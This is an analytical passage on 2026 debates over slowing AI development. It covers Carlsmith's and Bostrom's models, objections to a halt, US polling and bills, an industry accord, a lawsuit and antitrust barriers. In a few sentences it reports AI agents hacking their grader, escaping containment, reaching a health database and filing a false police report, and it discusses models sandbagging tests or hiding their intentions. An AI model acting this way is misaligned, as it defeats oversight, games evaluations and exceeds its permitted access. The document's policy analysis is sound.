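Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes a careful general argument for "capability restraint", the ability to steer or slow AI when safety requires it. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself. He asks opponents to consider the cases in which humanity would survive only by slowing down. He argues that anyone who accepts that such cases are realistic, but still rules out slowing down, is in effect planning for everyone to die in them.

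People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing is the better choice if your rival is rushing, since winning is safer than losing and leaves you in charge, but if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

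If extinction counts as 0 and a future led by your own country counts as 1, then on Carlsmith's numbers rushing alone is worth 0.5, and holding back together is worth 0.9 times the value you give to a future that neither side dominates. Holding back is therefore better if you value that shared future at more than about 56% of one you lead. Many governments might choose to hold back on those terms, but only if they believe the risks are close to this large. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his model fails for such a leader. He adds that expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces that its rival will never cooperate gives the rival a reason not to.

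A single company can also use its lead to work on safety, as in the surgical pause. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. Because a lead may be short, Carlsmith puts more hope in domestic regulation. He argues that a company whose product might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power stations and airliners, and wait for a neutral party to approve it.

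He wants any such system to include "green-lighting", a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough. A system that could only forbid steps would also block the experiments on advanced models that he considers the main reason to buy time. He differs here from supporters of a long halt, who would wait for broad scientific agreement before allowing superintelligence.

### What delay costs

Carlsmith concedes that a slowdown would lead to deaths even if it worked perfectly. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, such as nuclear war, that ends humanity's prospects. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations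 get. He thinks this reduction would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only people alive today, concluded that delays of more than a few years would rarely be worth it, even if the initial risk were 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

The calculation gives Carlsmith a reason to reject very high standards for resuming, such as formal proof of safety. Once researchers have made the easy safety gains, waiting to remove the last fraction of a percentage point of risk could do more harm than it prevents.

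Real slowdowns would have other drawbacks. An international system strong enough to restrain everyone could concentrate power over AI in very few hands. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian governments, and a clumsy attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. An overhang might also build up that society was unprepared for. Carlsmith expects the hardest problems to arise between countries, which might have to share secret methods to approve each other's models. He still wants governments to be able to slow AI down, but he accepts that the drawbacks could outweigh the benefits even while a serious risk from AI remained.

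### Is pacing too vague to enforce?

Even some supporters worry that pacing is only a slogan. Leicht admits that "no one knows what that means" in practice, and that every method he knows of is flawed. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why anyone would let the industry police itself, least of all the company that is winning. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he wrote that Amodei's proposals fail when examined in detail. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but METR has no such power over Anthropic.

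Karpf was right about the September plan. The November outline partly addresses his objection because its testers could block a release or a training run. A White House-sponsored accord also encourages similar evaluation across the industry. Congress would still have to pass the law and define a "significantly more capable" model, or a developer could split one large advance into several small ones to avoid the wait.

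Other supporters want adjustable rules because of the uncertainty. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends narrow measures that governments can tighten or relax as evidence arrives. These measures would slow AI most while it passes through the most critical range of abilities. The AI Futures Project would start with rules that are easy to check and add the risk limit later. Auditors can check when a model finished training, or how much compute went to customers, without agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

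A limit on progress itself would be much harder to enforce, because companies could train a model to do badly on the official tests, and because measurements are imprecise even when no one cheats. METR thought Anthropic's rate of progress could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. A regulator who had capped progress at twice the earlier rate could not have told whether Anthropic was complying.

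## The case that a halt would do more harm than good

Many people who oppose a halt accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. They think a ban would probably fail to prevent one, and might cause others. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case during the 2023 debate on pausing AI. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers make AI safer mainly by testing ideas on capable models, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it.
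2. A pause would confine them to existing models, so this work would slow down.
3. Any country could gain wealth and military power by staying out or cheating, so a pause that binds them all is unlikely.
4. A pause in only some countries would push the work towards less careful developers and let rivals catch up. When it ended, capabilities could jump too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes.
5. If a global pause did come about, the government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.
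6. A pause would therefore do more harm than good, whether or not it was global.

To answer her, a supporter of a halt must show either that a partial halt is worth having or that a global one is both achievable and safe.

Belrose supported her claim about safety research by pointing to the years before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and, in her view, much of their theorising misled the field. She expected research to stagnate again if a pause left researchers with nothing better than GPT-4. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The objection is weaker today because models have improved so much since then that researchers would have far more to study during a halt.

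Belrose was also more optimistic about alignment than later events justify. Engineers can read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. She argued that training would therefore almost certainly weaken any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan does not help a model earn approval. But training strengthens whatever earns a good grade, including cheating that nobody notices. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the system that graded them.

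### Would a temporary ban become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, put the chance of an "indefinite pause" at between 10% and 50%. By this he meant legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no predictable end. He described three ways it could happen. Governments could ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. They could keep extending a temporary ban. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power stations. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. His example is nuclear power in the United States, which is legal but has barely grown since 1990.

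Some of his other examples point the other way. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Restrictions imposed in 2013 on some genetic screening and in 2014 on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, also ended. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, by contrast, led to a 1963 treaty that is still in force. Barnett hand-picked these cases, so they show that both outcomes are possible but not how likely each is.

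His reasons for expecting an AI ban to last are more persuasive. If a model might hide its intentions even under close examination, a rule requiring proof of safety could be impossible to satisfy for decades. The longer a pause lasted, the more capabilities might jump once it was lifted, so governments would become more afraid to lift it. People who wanted the ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, would also defend it.

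Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, identifies procrastination as another risk. Leaders may keep postponing the launch because, each time the date arrives, the danger is immediate and most of the benefit is far off. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, unless a single country or international body controlled the timing.

The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a ban on a set date unless legislators renew it. A fixed review date is a weaker version. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as one way to stop an international authority from entrenching itself. They protect against inertia, because someone has to decide to keep the ban, but they offer little protection against a majority that wants to keep it. Germany's moratorium, for example, also had an end date.

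Scher and colleagues deliberately left an end date out of their treaty, so as written it is the kind of ban Barnett fears, but such a treaty may be more likely to collapse than to last forever. Carlsmith expects a halt of several decades to be hard to sustain, because new leaders could withdraw from it and many countries could eventually build advanced AI. Barnett also thinks a long ban would fail without extraordinary enforcement, and he fears that such enforcement would lead to tyranny.

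### The powers a lasting ban would need

Barnett compares banning AI to getting rid of tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would benefit from ending tax havens but have not managed to, because any country that offers low taxes attracts money from the rest. A country that broke an AI ban might gain much more. He concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

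Enforcement would also get harder over time. The price of computing power has halved every two to three years since 1945, so Barnett estimated that even a ban raising the cost of making chips by 1,000% might delay developers by only a decade. Using an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he suggested that developers might eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of computation that cost around $1 million in 2023. That is also the draft treaty's limit, so inspectors might have to lower it and search for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

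Research would be even harder to control. Better training methods often come from small experiments and published ideas, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to police what people write and say to each other. To show how far this could go, Barnett quotes a scene Bostrom imagined in an earlier essay, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that officials can monitor. The damage from such controls might outlast the ban. Barnett notes that decades of communist rule still affect how people in eastern Germany vote.

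Some people who want strong action against catastrophic risks also fear that a halt would concentrate power. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and power, argues that locking down, pausing or centralising AI would require "dramatic concentration of power". It favours building technical defences instead, because of the risk that a few people will control AI and no longer need anyone else's work.

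Defenders of a halt reply that governments already control nuclear material without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in many countries without governing them. The comparison works fairly well for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from very few suppliers, but less well for research. Better methods have been reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability by at least half every year, and research cannot do the same for the uranium needed for a bomb.

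Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use compute controls to prevent extremely dangerous AI for at least a few years. But he finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research anywhere in the world "extremely scary". The tyranny objection is therefore much stronger against a halt of several decades than against one of a few years. Governments might also abandon a ban rather than accept surveillance on that scale.

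A regulator can restrict a technology without owning it. The US aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them. Carlsmith thinks this separation would be much harder to maintain between rival countries, because they would not trust a neutral body with their secret methods. The countries might merge their AI projects instead, or the strongest might impose its own rules, and either would concentrate power. Unrestricted development could also concentrate power if one company or government pulled far ahead, so a fair assessment would compare the two dangers.

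Barnett agrees that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence was too abstract to justify a police state. His disagreement with supporters of a halt is therefore largely about how likely the catastrophe is.

### Lives lost to delay

The third argument is that people would die because of the delay. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, written a week after the 2023 letter, warned that a pause could delay treatments for Alzheimer's disease, earlier detection of cancer, and cheaper energy. This argument is weak against a six-month pause but much stronger against a halt lasting decades.

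Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive today.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one, in which case people would live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old and lives another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

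The more useful model asks when to launch. It has four inputs:

- *m₀*, the yearly risk of death today, 1/40 or 2.5%
- *m₁*, the yearly risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%
- *p₀*, the chance that launching now would kill everyone
- *r*, the rate at which safety research lowers that chance (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year)

The launch date that gives the most expected years of life is

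*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

and if the result is negative, it is best to launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives people 1,120 more years on average (80% of 1,400). Waiting lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year at first. But 2.5% of people die each year, and in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded, they miss out on a very long life, a loss equivalent to just under 2 points of risk a year. Waiting is therefore only slightly better than launching at first, and stops being worthwhile after 8.1 months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. A ten-year wait would cut the risk to 7%, but about 22% of people would die first, and the average would drop to about 1,023 years.

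*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many other combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

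The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at an intermediate pace, because very slow research makes waiting nearly useless and very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Some of the results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, but if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

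### Fast now, slow later

These figures assume that safety research always advances at the same rate. In a later version of the model, Bostrom assumes that it speeds up once researchers have the system to study. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems. A short pause once the system is available therefore reduces the risk much more than the same pause earlier.

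In one scenario in Bostrom's model, the system is five years away and the risk today is 20%. The best policy is to pause for 3.6 months once the system exists. If today's risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If developers could also choose how fast to get there, the best policy in the 20% case would be to build the system immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also base the length of the pause on test results, launching quickly if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

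The advice to hurry depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. In the model, the danger also begins at launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped the environment meant to contain them, which suggests that a much more capable system could be dangerous while researchers are still studying it.

### Whose lives count?

The strongest objection to the model is that it leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith calls "a morally glaring omission". Human extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas a delay would mostly postpone them. To account for them, Bostrom's formula can be adapted to maximise the chance that humanity survives to reach a safe superintelligence, replacing individual deaths with Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8.1 months to about 29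 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%.

That figure is oversimplified, because safety research probably would not keep up the same pace for 29 years, and other dangers could grow in the meantime. But it shows how much the result depends on whose interests are counted. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, modelled the choice for humanity as a whole and was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational. Many of the risks that are acceptable in Bostrom's model are far higher. Binder added that selfish decision-makers would take bigger risks than humanity should.

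Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, also objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model accounts for people's wellbeing but largely leaves out what they want. He doubts that many people would accept a substantial chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

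In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view among several and did not think it was the right one, all things considered. He also argued that governments do much more for their living citizens than for distant generations. Another participant pointed out that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to rule everyone else permanently.

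Delay would also do less harm if people could get the benefits another way. Keep The Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues that "Tool AI", which lacks the combination of high capability, generality and autonomy that makes AI hard to control, could provide almost everything people want without superintelligence. Carlsmith suspects that giving up this combination would sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. If such tools did lengthen lives, however, the best pause in Bostrom's own model would be longer. In the five-year scenario with a 50% risk, it grows from 1.3 to 6.1 years if, before the launch, the yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

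### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a real pause could make things worse, even if a perfect one would help. Some of the harms he lists could come from the campaign for a pause alone. It might draw attention to AI's strategic value and intensify competition between countries. AI companies and prominent researchers might unite in defence, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. The issue could become so polarised that careful legislation would be impossible, and a few campaigners might turn violent. If governments ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, people might not listen the next time.

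A pause would also do harm if it came at the wrong time or had the wrong rules. One that came too early could seem pointless and make people reluctant to try again. Poor rules might create paperwork without reducing the danger, a risk that also worries Leicht. Development could move to secret projects or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would shift work to the military, which would have less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Countries that had agreed to stop might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict.

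Bostrom also lists harms from a pause that holds. It could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic and more hostile to each other. The enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism, and the pause might never end. If it did end, unused chips and methods could make progress explosive.

A pause would also prolong the danger from existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this danger in a mathematical model of pacing. During a pause, nobody takes the risk of developing a more capable system, but existing systems remain dangerous. In the model, that remaining danger is *h*(*F*)*e*^(−*S*), where *h*(*F*) is the hazard at the current level of capability and *S* is how much researchers have learned about safety. Each extra unit of *S* cuts the danger by about 63%. A pause is worthwhile if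 what researchers learn removes more danger from later development than the extra months of exposure add.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so the list is not enough to establish that a pause would do more harm than good overall. Several items describe a pause that fails, which is as much a reason to design one well as a reason not to try. These items still matter because governments may adopt a pause quite different from the one campaigners asked for.

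The harms also depend on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more risk of bad rules and of work moving to the military. A strict worldwide ban could stop military work too, but it would be the most likely to become permanent because nobody anywhere could continue the work. If the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, Bostrom thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

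## Whether domestic politics can produce a workable slowdown

A slowdown would have to start in the United States, because most leading developers are there and subject to American law. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. It is much harder to turn that opinion into a law that slows frontier development without making matters worse, and several people tried in 2026.

### What voters want

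In a September 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The concern crossed party lines. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, the reason politicians most often give for not slowing down.

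A question about speed does not measure what people would give up or what they want done. In the same poll, about as many people cared about protecting workers as about human control, and most also wanted economic growth. The Associated Press interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who was worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pause in training frontier models would not keep those trucks off the road. He and someone who fears extinction could both answer "too fast" but want quite different laws.

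Voters also need a way to reward or punish politicians over the issue. Few people in the poll thought that either party would handle AI better, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's record on it. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll and Hashim's conclusion could both be right, since people who call an issue important when a pollster names it might have voted the same way without it.

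Even a bill with majority support can be blocked at several points. The Speaker decides which bills the House votes on, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto the result. Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws ran into these obstacles and failed to get it through Congress. Trump then issued an executive order against the state laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier, 2026) describes the order as a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

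Industry money is a less convincing explanation than it was. By June, AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, had put $43.3 million into congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By 6 November, Gage's count had reached $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups wanting stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's allies. Two of the groups wanting stricter rules targeted eleven candidates between them, and all eleven lost. Some might have lost anyway in such a one-sided election, but members of Congress now have less reason to think that only the industry's allies can hurt them.

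### Five attempts in 2026

| Month | Attempt | What it would do | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Data-centre moratorium bill | Stop the construction of data centres and restrict chip exports | Not law |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development | Not law |
| September | White House accord | Commit companies to internal controls and outside audits | In effect, but voluntary |
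| October | Anthropic's draft bill | Require outside evaluation and let courts block dangerous models | Leaked, with a rewrite promised |
| November | California lawsuit | Stop five companies from developing or deploying new models | No ruling reported |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the American left, introduced the March bill. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with their concerns. Moderate Democrats, including Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First".

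Sanders went further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. That month Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

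The September bill came at a bad time. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) described a new urgency among some members after company leaders issued a series of grim warnings, but most members were about to leave Washington until after the election. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would "lose our edge to China". The two chambers had dozens of AI bills before them, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

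The White House accord had the opposite problem, since it was easy to agree on but required little. Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that make frontier models:

- controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
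- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems

None of these measures limits the rate of progress, and a company that ignores them breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions that the measures might eventually become law, so it could serve as a first draft of that law.

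Anthropic's own bill showed how much a company might want to soften such a law. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators would not have needed a licence, that the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that catastrophe was imminent, and that the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The outline Amodei published in November was stricter about testing and left more room for state laws. The criticism may have contributed to these changes, though Anthropic could also have planned them already.

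### Asking a court instead

On 12 November, four non-profit groups tried to bypass Congress by filing a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

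The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence. The groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property, and California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation's diverted resources can count as such a loss.

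Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the AI companies themselves. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a warning to investors in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The incidents it cites include an AI agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

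The groups face a difficult case. Hacking is already illegal, but no law specifically forbids training a more capable model, so they must persuade a judge that the development itself is unlawful or unfair. California courts can also decline to apply this law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, and freezing frontier AI development would plainly require that. The suit could still matter without a freeze, because the groups could obtain internal documents if it reaches discovery. It might also make executives more careful about admitting risks in public, which would make those risks harder for outsiders to judge.

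### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Speaker Johnson suggested that the companies could act by themselves: "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." Their leaders seemed willing. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September. Each company is free to slow down alone, as Anthropic has done, but they could be breaking the law if they agreed to do it together.

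The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose, and weigh the effects of others. If several companies agreed to hold back their next models, they would compete less to improve their products, and a court might see the agreement as a limit on output. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years for criminal violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

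The closest precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay developing and installing devices that reduce pollution. The companies settled by promising not to do so. They had allegedly wanted to avoid making cars cleaner, whereas AI companies would be trying to make AI safer, but good intentions offer limited protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept public safety as a defence, and said that arguments for exempting an industry should be made to Congress.

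The president's approval would not give the companies antitrust immunity either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that companies are not immune just because officials knew of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House accord commits its signers to meet regularly and develop safety standards. These meetings are fairly low-risk while they cover testing methods and security, but would become much riskier if the companies began to discuss when to train or release their next models.

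The antitrust obstacle would disappear if Congress required the slowdown itself, because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with each other. They can legally lobby for such a law together. Congress could also pass an exemption that let the companies coordinate delays under official supervision but still barred them from discussing prices or customers. Hammond wants roughly this kind of exemption, which Hanley and Rao call a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to wait would also protect the leading companies' profits from their current models and could make it harder for smaller companies to catch up.

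Two existing procedures might reduce the legal risk for AI companies that agree to slow down, without a new law. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not currently intend to sue over a planned agreement, though customers and states could still sue. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against competition claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But Congress designed it mainly to increase production, so it may not cover an agreement to limit production.

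### The president and the new Congress

Trump's statements during the autumn varied more than his policy. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed the accord, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He has become more willing to admit the risks, but he has not supported any binding limit on the speed of development.

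The midterms still made a law more likely. The morning after the vote, Hashim expected the Democrats to end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 members of the House. With those numbers, they would need only four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. They would also need Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

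Hashim thinks Congress will pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and official approval of the most powerful models. He expects it to be tougher than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He also thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could make him rethink his advisers' approach and because AI companies are softening their opposition. This was a quick prediction, and Trump's remarks two weeks later count against it. Amodei's proposals have so far had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

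An approval rule would slow AI development only if officials refused some models or the tests took long enough to delay the next round of training. If the tests took a week and every model passed, companies would carry on much as before.

Voters did more to restrain the industry locally. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states, went against the industry. Hashim expects new Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict construction further, and quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the elections. Because so much borrowed money is now invested in AI, losses like these could make politicians hesitate to restrict the industry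 further.

### Leicht's case against a national pause

These victories would not reassure Anton Leicht, whose ideas for pacing came up earlier. In his March 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue*, he argues that even people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe should oppose a pause, because the version that American politics would produce is not the one they want.

Leicht argues that successful bipartisan bills usually have support from moderates in both parties, but the pause appeals mainly to the populist left and right. Moderates distrust ideas with that kind of support, and earlier causes that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit-card interest, made little progress. Moderates can also condemn the pause to show that their own AI bills are not hostile to technology. He therefore thinks a pause could pass only if almost everyone with a complaint about AI joined forces, perhaps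 after some great upheaval.

Such a coalition would include people worried about jobs, the environment, concentrated wealth and extinction. It would be stronger when blocking a bill, as it was against the federal override of state laws, because its members would not have to agree on an alternative. To pass a bill, they would have to bargain over the details, and the members worried about extinction have the weakest lobby. Those members might get a pause without a ban on chip exports, or restrictions on releasing models but not on how companies use them internally.

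Timing makes this worse because the international treaty that serious supporters of a pause want would take years to negotiate, while the politicians behind the bill would want a success before the next presidential primaries. Leicht thinks they would probably pass a national ban once they had the votes and leave the treaty for later.

Leicht thinks that outcome would be worse than no pause. Chips, money and researchers would move to other countries, where American voters could no longer influence the work, and a single country that refused to join a later treaty could become the new centre of development. He also considers the present situation unusually fortunate, because the supply of compute keeps progress gradual, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. The industry might lose all three advantages if it had to start again elsewhere.

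Leicht describes the coalition as too weak to pass a law, but also as dangerous because it might pass one. These views are in some tension, though he can hold both because a small chance of a very bad law is still worth worrying about. However, the less likely the law is, the more his case depends on his other claim, that campaigning for a pause makes better measures politically harder to adopt.

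### How the argument has held up

Some of what has happened since March supports Leicht. Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon were still finding common ground in September, when *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described the "strange bedfellows" that the backlash to AI was creating. Yet neither of Sanders's bills became law. The measures that did pass were of the kind Leicht predicted. People can vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills or the noise, but a town that blocks one cannot control what a company trains elsewhere.

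The elections weakened his first step. A Senate with 56 Democrats could pass a bill with help from any four Republicans, so it would not need the populist right. But it would need the moderate Democrats who attacked the March bill. The elections made a law on testing or pacing more likely than it was in the spring, but they raised the chance of a halt much less.

By November, Leicht thought that Congress might act regardless of what China did. He had earlier feared a national measure with no treaty behind it, and his response now is to prepare pacing methods in advance. He had already expected the politics to be favourable for a while. His *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, written before the elections, advised people who wanted AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the midterms and get it passed before the primaries. If he is right, supporters of a slowdown have about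 a year to get legislation through.

The last step in his argument, that a national pause would be worse than none, is untested because no country has tried one. Whether it holds depends mostly on how quickly followers would catch up. A pacing law that slowed American companies by less than their lead would still leave them ahead, while a moratorium that stopped them for years might not, so the objection applies much more to the March bill than to Amodei's outline.

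### Could radical demands or an accident change the votes?

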